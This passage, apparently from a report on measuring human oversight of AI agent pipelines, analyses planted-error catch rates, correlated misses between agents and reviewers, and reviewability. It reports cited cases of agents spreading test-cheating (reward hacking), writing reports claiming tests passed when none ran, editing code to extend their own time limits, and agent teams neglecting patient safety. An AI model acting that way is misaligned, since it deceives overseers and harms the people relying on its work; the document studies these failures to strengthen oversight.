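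Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* that a catch rate can mislead when it is reported without a false-alarm rate. They had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models caught practically every planted error and named the right requirement in 98% of those catches. But one model, despite its near-perfect catch rate, went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96% when they came with a longer account of how an assistant had checked them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the similar point that measures of accuracy and agreement can hide a change in the decision threshold of people who take advice from AI.

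However, ranking A above B relies on the assumption in the formula for $d'$ that suspicion varies as much among faulty items as among sound ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners examine bags normally and then under instructions to report threats more readily. The screeners' $d'$ fell under those instructions, although their ability presumably hadn't changed. This is probably because some threats are harder to detect than others, so suspicion varies more among bags that contain one.

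Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;[z(H) - s\,z(F)],$$

where $s$ is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a threat. A second experiment, with 124 screeners, put $s$ at about 0.5. With that value, reviewer A scores 1.13 and reviewer B scores 1.62, so B is now the better discriminator. The order reverses whenever $s$ is below about 0.8.

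Faults in agents' work surely vary in difficulty too, so this applies beyond luggage. A company can estimate $s$ by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision, because their answers show what they would have caught with a stricter or looser threshold. Until then, it should report $H$ and $F$ side by side and not use a single score to decide which reviewer is better.

### How many planted errors are enough

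Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. Her measured catch rate is 60%, but 20 is a small number and she may have been lucky or unlucky. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{k^2}{2n} \pm k\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{k^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{k^2}{n}}, \qquad k = 1.96,$$

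where $\hat p$ is the measured rate and $n$ the number of planted errors. For 12 out of 20 it runs from about 39% to 78%. The reviewer may miss most faults or catch more than three quarters of them.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many planted errors. A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate of 84%. A decision to give a system more autonomy based on its reviewers' catch rate should therefore use the lower end of the interval.

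Comparing catch rates takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% in the morning to 40% in the afternoon, the company would need about 97 planted errors in each half of the day. Ghanem wants a separate interval for every class of fault. This is sensible, because a reviewer may be good at catching arithmetic errors and poor at catching security ones. But splitting 100 planted errors among five classes leaves only 20 in each, so each interval is as wide as before.

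If the company plants two errors a day for each of its two reviewers, it will take 50 working days to collect 100 results per person. If it only wants to know whether its review works, and not which reviewer is better, it can pool their results and get a useful answer sooner.

### Estimating what nobody found

Planted errors measure how well people find faults that the company already knows about. *Capture-recapture* estimates how many real faults remain, without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

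For reviewers, the "marks" are the errors that the first person found. Suppose two reviewers separately examine the same work. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all errors, her 10 must be half of the total:

$$\hat N = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

Together they have found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ different errors, so about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If they had found 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 still unfound.

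The calculation assumes that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder for the second one to find. This is rarely true. Imagine 20 errors, of which 10 are easy and 10 are hard, and two equally good reviewers who each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average each finds 10 errors, and they share 8.2. The formula then gives a total of

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{8.2} \approx 12.2.$$

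Together, the reviewers have found 11.8 different errors and missed 8.2, nearly all of them hard. The formula's estimate of less than one missed error is too low because the reviewers tend to find the same easy errors, and in the formula, high agreement implies that they have found almost everything.

Errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the calculation. Litvak's seven omissions were errors of this kind. He knew about them only because he had made them himself, and he couldn't have discovered them by comparing the systems' reports with one another.

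Other departures from the assumption make the estimate too high instead. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic, for example, they will find few of the same errors. But two people with the same training who see the same summary from the same agents probably share many blind spots, and a second reviewer who has read the first one's comments will share even more of them. A high estimate of unfound errors is therefore a good reason to look again, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few errors remain.

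### Does the test measure real reviewing?

Reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors. The clearest warning comes from a different American programme, in which testers carried prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff organised these tests. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse against the contractor's testers. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, and officials attributed this to closer communication with the airports about the contractor's findings.

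Screeners can also recognise some projected images. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged 24% to contain a visible flaw, such as a bomb at an odd angle, and 26% to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%), so the researchers recommend projecting more of the threats into bags.

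A company can run a similar check before it tests its reviewers. It mixes planted errors with real ones from its records and asks engineers who won't be taking the test to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the company needs more realistic planted errors. Reusing real errors would help, as long as the reviewers haven't seen them before.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than real ones, even when nobody recognises them as tests. For this reason, Riz à Porta and colleagues expect the 88% to overstate how many real threats airport screeners would catch. They still think the scores are suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do well in a separate certification test.

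Planting faults of graded difficulty shows more about what a reviewer catches. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, ranging from subtle to blatant. The strongest AI systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of even the blatant ones. Easy faults are also informative when people miss them. The command Anthropic planted was clearly dangerous, so its testers would probably have blocked even fewer subtly dangerous ones.

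Adjusting the difficulty afterwards can also make scores harder to compare over time. The TSA may replace a projected image that nearly everyone catches, and may review one that many people miss in case it is unrealistically hard. This keeps the test useful for training, but the average score can then change because of the images rather than the screeners. A company that wants to track its catch rate over several years should keep some planted errors at a fixed level of difficulty.

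Planting errors also makes them more common. If the hypothetical company adds four a day, its reviewers see 12 faulty items in 404 instead of 8 in 400, an increase from 2% to about 3%. Because of the rare-target effect, the test may improve the performance it measures. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an AI reviewer of financial statements, which checked more entries when the researchers told it that errors were more frequent, though this is not direct evidence about people.

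Airports want this effect, since they project threats mainly to make them less rare. A company can also welcome it if it plants errors permanently, because the measured catch rate then describes the queue as it actually runs, planted errors included. The rate is misleading if the company plants errors for a month, stops, and assumes that reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors. To measure the effect, the company could plant errors at different rates in different weeks, although it would need many planted errors to detect a modest change.

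### What testing does to staff

An employer can also use planted errors to punish people, and airport screeners already face direct consequences for low scores. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In the United States, a screener who misses the monthly target must take remedial training. A screener who can't recognise a bomb shouldn't be screening bags, but one month's score can be a poor measure of that ability.

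Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults on average, and her employer plants 20 a month and requires her to catch at least 70% of them. She has about a 9% chance of failing in any given month through bad luck alone, and about a two in three chance of failing at least once in a year. An employer that disciplines people for a single bad month will mostly discipline good reviewers.

There is little evidence on how hidden tests affect staff. The closest evidence comes from the TSA's annual certification exam, though screeners know about that exam in advance. Screeners told the agency that parts of it caused unnecessary anxiety that affected their performance. In 2015 the TSA divided the exam into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before some practical tests. Pass rates rose, and officials credited the changes. The higher pass rates could mean that screeners had been too anxious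 to show their real ability, or just that the exam had become easier.

The objection is weaker if the company tells reviewers that it plants errors, without telling them when, and agrees beforehand how it will use the results. It can also tell a reviewer right after she decides that the item was a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research linking feedback to motivation, and expect screeners to value their scores more if the images look realistic. The company should also examine its results by workload, time of day and type of fault before it compares individuals. If both reviewers miss most faults at 108 seconds an item, the company is giving them too little time, and retraining them won't help.

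Weber and Taneja's design responds to poor review by restricting the system. If reviewers keep approving in seconds without opening the evidence, the system is no longer allowed to admit new scripts of that kind unattended, and nobody has to prove that a particular person was careless. The same rule would work with a measured catch rate. When the rate falls too low, the agents would produce less until the reviewers can keep up. Individual scores would still matter if, after a hundred or more planted errors, one reviewer has caught far fewer than a colleague with the same queue. She should be the first to hear about it, and the company should find out whether she lacks training or was given the harder shift.

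## What a person adds after the agents have checked one another

In a self-supervising agent system, the human reviewer sees only work that has passed the agents' own checks. If a company plants errors directly in her queue, her catch rate will include some that the agents would have stopped anyway. Her contribution depends on how many faults she can catch that the agents miss.

### When two checks miss the same faults

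Suppose the agents' checks miss 11% of faulty items and the reviewer misses 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets past both, 5.5%, only if the faults the agents miss are no harder for her than the rest. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee worked out what happens when that condition fails, for separately written programs that follow the same specification. Ghanem applies their result to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it, and the same algebra works for two checks in a row.

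For a faulty item $x$, let $a(x)$ be the probability that the agents' checks miss the fault, and $h(x)$ the probability that the reviewer misses it. Assume that neither verdict on an item influences the other, so the probability that both miss it is $a(x)h(x)$. Averaging over all faulty items gives

$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[a\,h] = E[a]\,E[h] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,h),$$

where $E$ means the average. The covariance is positive when the items that are hard for the agents also tend to be hard for the reviewer.

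Comparing two faulty items, $x$ and $y$, picked at random shows why this is the usual case. If the item that is harder for the agents is always at least as hard for the reviewer, then $[a(x)-a(y)]\,[h(x)-h(y)]$ is never negative. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. It is zero if either check misses every fault at the same rate.

In this invented example, half the faults are easy and half are hard.

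| | Agents miss | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Hard faults | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| All faults | 11% | 50% | 8.2% |

8.2% of faults get past both the agents and the reviewer, compared with the 5.5% expected from multiplying their miss rates. The reviewer catches half of all faults, but only about a quarter of those the agents miss ($1 - 8.2/11 \approx 25\%$).

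The *coincident-failure ratio* is how often two checks miss the same error, divided by how often they would if their misses were independent:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{agents miss}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses})}.$$

The ratio here is $8.2/5.5 \approx 1.5$. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent, and a higher ratio means the two checks tend to miss the same faults. The ratio also equals the reviewer's miss rate on faults the agents missed, divided by her miss rate on all faults. Ghanem's version compares how often a verifier misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently.

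Two checks can't both miss more faults than the better one misses alone, so the ratio $\rho$ can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two miss rates. This makes the ratio easy to misread, because a reviewer who misses nearly everything will always have a ratio close to 1.

### The overlap in Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows a rough calculation, because both a tester and the classifier judged each dangerous command. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one of them blocked. The other counts follow by subtraction. Anthropic did not calculate the ratio below, which is based on these counts.

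| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, or 5.2%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about

$$1{,}053 \times \frac{910}{1{,}053} \times \frac{116}{1{,}053} \approx 100$$

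commands. They both missed 110, so the ratio is about 1.1. That sounds close to independence, but the testers missed so many commands that the ratio could not have exceeded 1.16 even if they had blocked none of the 116. The two catch rates show the overlap more clearly.

The classifier would have stopped 137 of the 143 commands that testers blocked, so adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's raises the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked 13.6% of commands, but a company that credited human review with that full figure would mostly be counting commands the classifier would have stopped anyway.

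The 5.2% comes from only six blocks among 116 commands, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%. If the classifier's misses were independent of the testers', six or fewer blocks would happen less than 1% of the time, so the overlap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the overlap, because the testers' block rate fell as sessions grew longer while the classifier's stayed flat. More likely, some of the commands looked harmless to both.

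A second caution is that the testers judged both the commands the classifier would have blocked and those it allowed, and the calculation combines their verdicts with the classifier's afterwards. A person reviewing after the classifier would know that it had already passed the command, and might well look less carefully. That would also break the assumption that the verdicts don't influence each other. Ghanem predicts that a reviewer's misses will overlap more with the machine's when she sees its verdict before recording her own. Nobody has tested this directly, but a company could by showing the agents' verdicts to half its reviewers before they decide and to the other half afterwards.

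To measure what its reviewers add, a company should run planted errors through the agents' checks first and put only those that survive in a reviewer's queue. If the checks stop 89% of them, the company needs about 900 planted errors for 100 to reach a reviewer. It can run these checks in advance, since the agents' verdicts cost little. Ghanem recommends using a separate ratio for each class of fault and measuring again whenever a model changes. A company that updates its agents every few weeks may find it hard to measure that often, because collecting a hundred results per reviewer can take months.

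### Fewer faults, and harder ones

Good internal checks also make faults rarer. Suppose the hypothetical company's 8 faulty items among 400 were counted before the agents checked one another's work. If the checks catch 89% of them and the agents repair what they catch, 0.88 faulty items a day remain, and the fault rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%. Each of the two reviewers then sees about one faulty item every two days instead of four a day.

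In the baggage-screening experiments, people already missed a much larger share of targets when only 1% of the bags contained one. The catch rate would probably fall further at 0.2%, though nobody has measured this for agents' work. This effect adds to that of the covariance, which lowers the catch rate because the remaining faults are harder. Rarity makes the reviewer less likely to find even a fault of the same difficulty.

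If the reviewers catch a quarter of the faults that get through, as in the example above, they catch one every four or five working days. If the rarity of faults halves their catch rate, they catch one every nine days, or one for every 3,600 items they examine. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would wrongly reject about 36 sound items in that time. Nearly all their objections would be mistaken, which might discourage them from objecting again.

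The company is still much better off with the internal checks. Reviewers who catch half the faults would release 4 faulty items a day without those checks, but release about 0.8 a day with them, even if they catch only an eighth of the faults the agents miss. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the agents' checks, though, and the reviewers now spend the same 12 hours a day to prevent about one faulty release every nine days.

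### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The number of faults that reach the reviewer depends on whether the agents' checks are independent. Three independent checks that each miss 11% of faults would together miss about 0.1%, but if all three miss the same faults, they still miss 11%.

In a classic 1986 test of independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five agent systems that used 23 models between them. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed an entry test, and the researchers ran those on a million random inputs.

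At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faults came from the same geometrical mistake. The specification concerned the smallest circle that encloses three points, but several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. An agent that made the same mistake while checking would approve the faulty program.

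Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The reduction is large partly because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the 387, and voting easily removes a lone bad result. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the voters share.

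In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the gain that fully independent failures would have allowed, and single-model groups achieved 24%. Failures coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a company that prompts one model to play several roles probably gains little independence.

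These experiments concern agents that write code. There is also evidence about models as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are, after allowing for the agreement one would expect from their accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

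$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

The similarity measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Nine models then judged written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct, although the larger model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

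Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similar errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

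It is less clear whether models' errors overlap more as models improve. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study made mistakes less like those of other models, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in similar ways. The two studies used different tasks, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested, so a company cannot safely assume that either trend holds for the agents it uses now. The finding that models' errors overlap is much more secure and appears in all of this work.

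### Agents in teams

The overlap described so far comes from similar training or from parts of a task that are hard for everyone. Agents that work together can also fail together because of how they divide the work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. Meeting both requirements was impossible on the data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

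Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable of the five models tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance on one task, or when working alone, was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave.

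Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though that figure is less certain because another Claude model labelled the behaviour and knew how each run had turned out. On the news task, the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

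Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewing agents to consider the safety of the whole system. Making one agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining this with a written safety specification from the project manager worked most reliably. Approvals from eight agents are therefore weak evidence for the person who approves the final output if each agent examined only its own part. She would benefit more from knowing whether any agent had run the complete product on realistic data.

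Faults can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. The agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

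In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. So a check can catch almost every cheat and still leave other agents an example to copy. Warnings from honest agents worked better. After one cheater's work appeared, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

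Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that honest code could not pass, so the percentages don't measure how common cheating is in ordinary work. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In large networks of agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

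Even so, given this result, a final reviewer should expect to see code written only to pass a test, because it is especially likely to get past the agents' automated checks. Such faults may also come in clusters, so a reviewer who finds one should check the work of other agents that could see the faulty code, even if an earlier check rejected that code.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't always stop an error from spreading. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

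### A research pipeline with an AI auditor

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a working pipeline that carries out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, and updates it as new papers appear. The pipeline combines agents, an auditing agent and a small amount of human checking. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models screened 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. An agent built on Claude, another company's model, then audited a random sample of 30 papers at each of the three stages.

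The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. The second-stage disagreements were cases where the auditor couldn't get the full text, so they are weak evidence about whether the original decisions were right. At the extraction stage, it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

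Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but by the same interval used for planted errors, as many as 11% of papers could still contain one, or nearly 50 of the 420. The researchers note that models from different families may make similar errors, and an error both make looks like agreement. The auditor drew its own sample, so the human checks don't show how often it missed what a person would have found. If people and the auditor examined the same papers, the researchers could fill in a table like the one for Anthropic's testers, although 30 papers with few errors would be far too small a sample.

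In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Most of these experiments are probably a poor match for final-output review, where a person can only stop or return finished work, but they make it unsafe to assume that adding a person to a capable system improves the result. The meta-analysis also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though that comparison doesn't prove that the division of labour was the cause.

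### Checks that fail differently

An independent check doesn't have to come from a person. Ghanem argues that different models, ordinary test programs and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the faults they cover. A program that detects memory errors, for example, doesn't share a language model's biases about which code looks normal. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help.

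The experiments on code partly support him. Voting helped groups of different models more than it helped copies of one model, and the least similar pair that Nogueira and colleagues tested achieved up to 69% of the gain possible if the two were independent. But they also found that no combination beat the best single model, so a company may do better to replace a weak checking agent than to add another. The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent, because companies train on much of the same public material. Ghanem wants the overlap measured for each pair.

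Ordinary tests are independent of the model, but they cover only what someone wrote them to check, and they are reliable only if the agents can't change them. A test can confirm that a refund program calculates the amount correctly, but not that the company's refund policy is fair. Even a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Ghanem therefore argues that only people should decide what the system should do, be accountable for it, and have the power to stop it.

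This suggests a better use of the final reviewer than repeating the agents' checks. Return to the invented example, in which the reviewer catches half of all faults but only a quarter of those that reach her. Suppose she stops looking for the faults that the agents usually catch and concentrates on the rest. She now misses 80% of the faults that are easy for the agents and 20% of the hard ones. Her overall catch rate is still 50%, but the share of faults that both checks miss becomes

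$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.20}{2} = 2.8\%.$$

The coincident-failure ratio falls to about 0.5, and she catches about 75% of the faults that reach her. Her catch rate on all faults would not change, although she now catches three times as many of those that reach her. To direct her attention this way, the company has to know which kinds of fault its agents tend to miss, so it needs to measure both their catch rate and hers for each kind.

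## Measuring whether an error could have been seen

Telling a reviewer to look for the faults that agents tend to miss helps only if she can find them in what she receives. At the end of a pipeline, she usually gets a product, a summary and some test results. If the product is a report and none of this material shows that the agents used last year's exchange rate, she will approve it however carefully she reads.

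### Two reasons for a miss

*Reviewability*, $v$, is the share of planted errors that competent reviewers find when they have ample time and the same material as the working reviewer. *Diligence*, $c$, is the fraction of that ceiling that reviewers reach at their real workload. (It has nothing to do with the threshold $c$ of signal detection theory.) The working catch rate is then

$$d = v \times c.$$

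Suppose a company has one queue of supplier payments and another of research reports, and its reviewers catch 36% of the faults in each.

| | Payments | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewability, $v$ | 90% | 40% |
| Diligence, $c$ | 40% | 90% |
| Catch rate now | 36% | 36% |
| Catch rate if more time raises $c$ to 80% (payments) or 100% (reports) | 72% | 40% |
| Catch rate if better material raises $v$ to 100% (payments) or 80% (reports) | 40% | 72% |

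Payment reviewers could see nearly all faults but are too rushed to find them, so they need more time. Report reviewers already find nine tenths of the faults visible in their material, so hiring more of them would achieve little, but giving them the data and code behind each report might double the number they catch.

To measure reviewability and diligence, the company gives planted errors to working reviewers in the usual way and to equally skilled reviewers who aren't under time pressure. If the unhurried group finds 60 of 100 errors and the working group finds 30 of another 100, reviewability is about 60% and diligence is about 50% (30% divided by 60%). Diligence is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 36% to 70%.

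A company that already plants errors to test reviewers may know what share of them a reviewer could have seen, because it discards the ones that aren't visible in the reviewer's material. If it discards 40 of 100, reviewability is 60%, and the catch rate on the remaining 60 measures diligence alone. A reviewer who catches 30 of those 60 has a working catch rate of 30%, because the discarded errors still count toward the total. If the company left them out, it would overstate her working catch rate as 50%.

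"Ample time" needs a limit, because a specialist with a week could redo the agents' work and find almost any error. A sensible limit is the longest review the company would pay for. The two groups also need similar skills, or the company will mistake a lack of knowledge for a lack of diligence.

### How agents' work hides its errors

The simplest obstacle to seeing an error is the length of what the reviewer must read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer with 108 seconds would read about 6% of the text.

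Errors also tend to start early in a run, while the final reviewer looks at the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. It typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. A reviewer who read the full record would therefore often have seen evidence of the error, while one who received only the answer might have seen none.

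Wang and colleagues judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs (33%). This is close to an estimate of reviewability, but a weak one, because a language model made the judgements from the records and nobody tested what human reviewers would find. All the runs were also question-answering or programming tasks in closed test environments.

Some errors leave the output looking right. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the allowed margin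 and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached the number.

A person who sees only the number can't detect that error, so its reviewability is zero for them. The error would still matter, because the next group of flies may not have such a typical member. A person who sees only an agent's result also can't tell whether the agent broke a rule to get it. Passi and Singh recall that in 2024 Sakana AI was testing a system for automated research when some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A paper written from the results could leave this out.

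A reviewer could have seen another of the laboratory's errors, but only by looking in the right place. Counting starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one video frame, yet the code runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible. These cases come from a single laboratory, so they show how such errors escape notice but not how often.

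### Summaries written by the agent under review

A reviewer who can't read the whole record usually reads the agent's own account of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such accounts with the automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final report with four claims. The reports referred to about 9% of the actions.

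That share overstates the problem, since nobody needs to hear about every file an agent opened. A bigger concern is that some reports claimed work that doesn't appear in the log. In one, the agent wrote that all tests passed, but the log contained only text searches through the test files, and no test had run. In another, the agent wrote that it had sent its changes to the shared code, but the log contained no such command.

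When an agent did what it had planned, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). This suggests that a match between the report and the plan a reviewer approved should give her little reassurance, because the two can match even when the agent did something else.

The comparison is coarse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted all plans, actions and claims into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and a typical report had only four claims. They also used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but its judgments matched their own for only 56% of a sample of 99 claims. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' reports are false.

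### What developers do when checking costs too much

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee software agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers found agents' code slow to understand because they hadn't written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Corrections also took a lot of effort to check, because an agent asked to fix one fault might alter several other places, and developers felt they had to review everything again. At some point checking takes as much effort as doing the work, and nobody will do the checking.

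To work around this, the developers trusted the agent's plan and its passing tests, and some also skimmed its explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when a subject was unfamiliar. One used two agents on the same task and felt safer when they agreed, although models often make the same mistakes.

One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on him or her to know exactly how it worked. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit". The second developer was diligent, but only someone who knew what correct Go looks like could have seen an error in the code. Reviewability therefore depends on both the material and the reader.

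The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and for a prototype that will never go live they are surely right. Relying on tests is harder to defend. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do, but it is very doubtful that both conditions would hold. The interviews show how developers decide when to stop checking, but they can't show how many faults get through. An experiment published in October 2026 comes closer to measuring that.

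### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault the checks didn't detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

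One task was to add up a member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

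| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

A final reviewer only has to recognise a fault to reject the work. By that standard the participants caught 32 of 71, or 45%.

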